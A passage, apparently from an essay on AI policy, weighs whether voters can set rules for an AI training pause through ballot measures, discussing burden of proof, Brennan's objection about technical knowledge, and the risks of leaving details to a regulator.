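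Voters could still decide what happens when experts disagree. They could require a company to show that a system is safe before training it, or require the government to show that it is dangerous before stopping it. That choice would often matter more than the exact limit, and voters don't need technical knowledge to make it. They only need to decide whether it would be worse to stop a safe system or allow a dangerous one.

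Brennan's objection is therefore strongest against a ballot measure that permanently fixes a technical threshold, and much weaker against one that sets an aim and a burden of proof. The objection also applies to the alternatives, since few members of Congress could explain the threshold either. But a measure that leaves the details to a regulator gives unwilling officials more ways to weaken it, as California's legislators did with the official language. Campaigners for an AI pause would have to choose between a precise rule that could soon be out of date and a flexible one that depends on who runs the agency.
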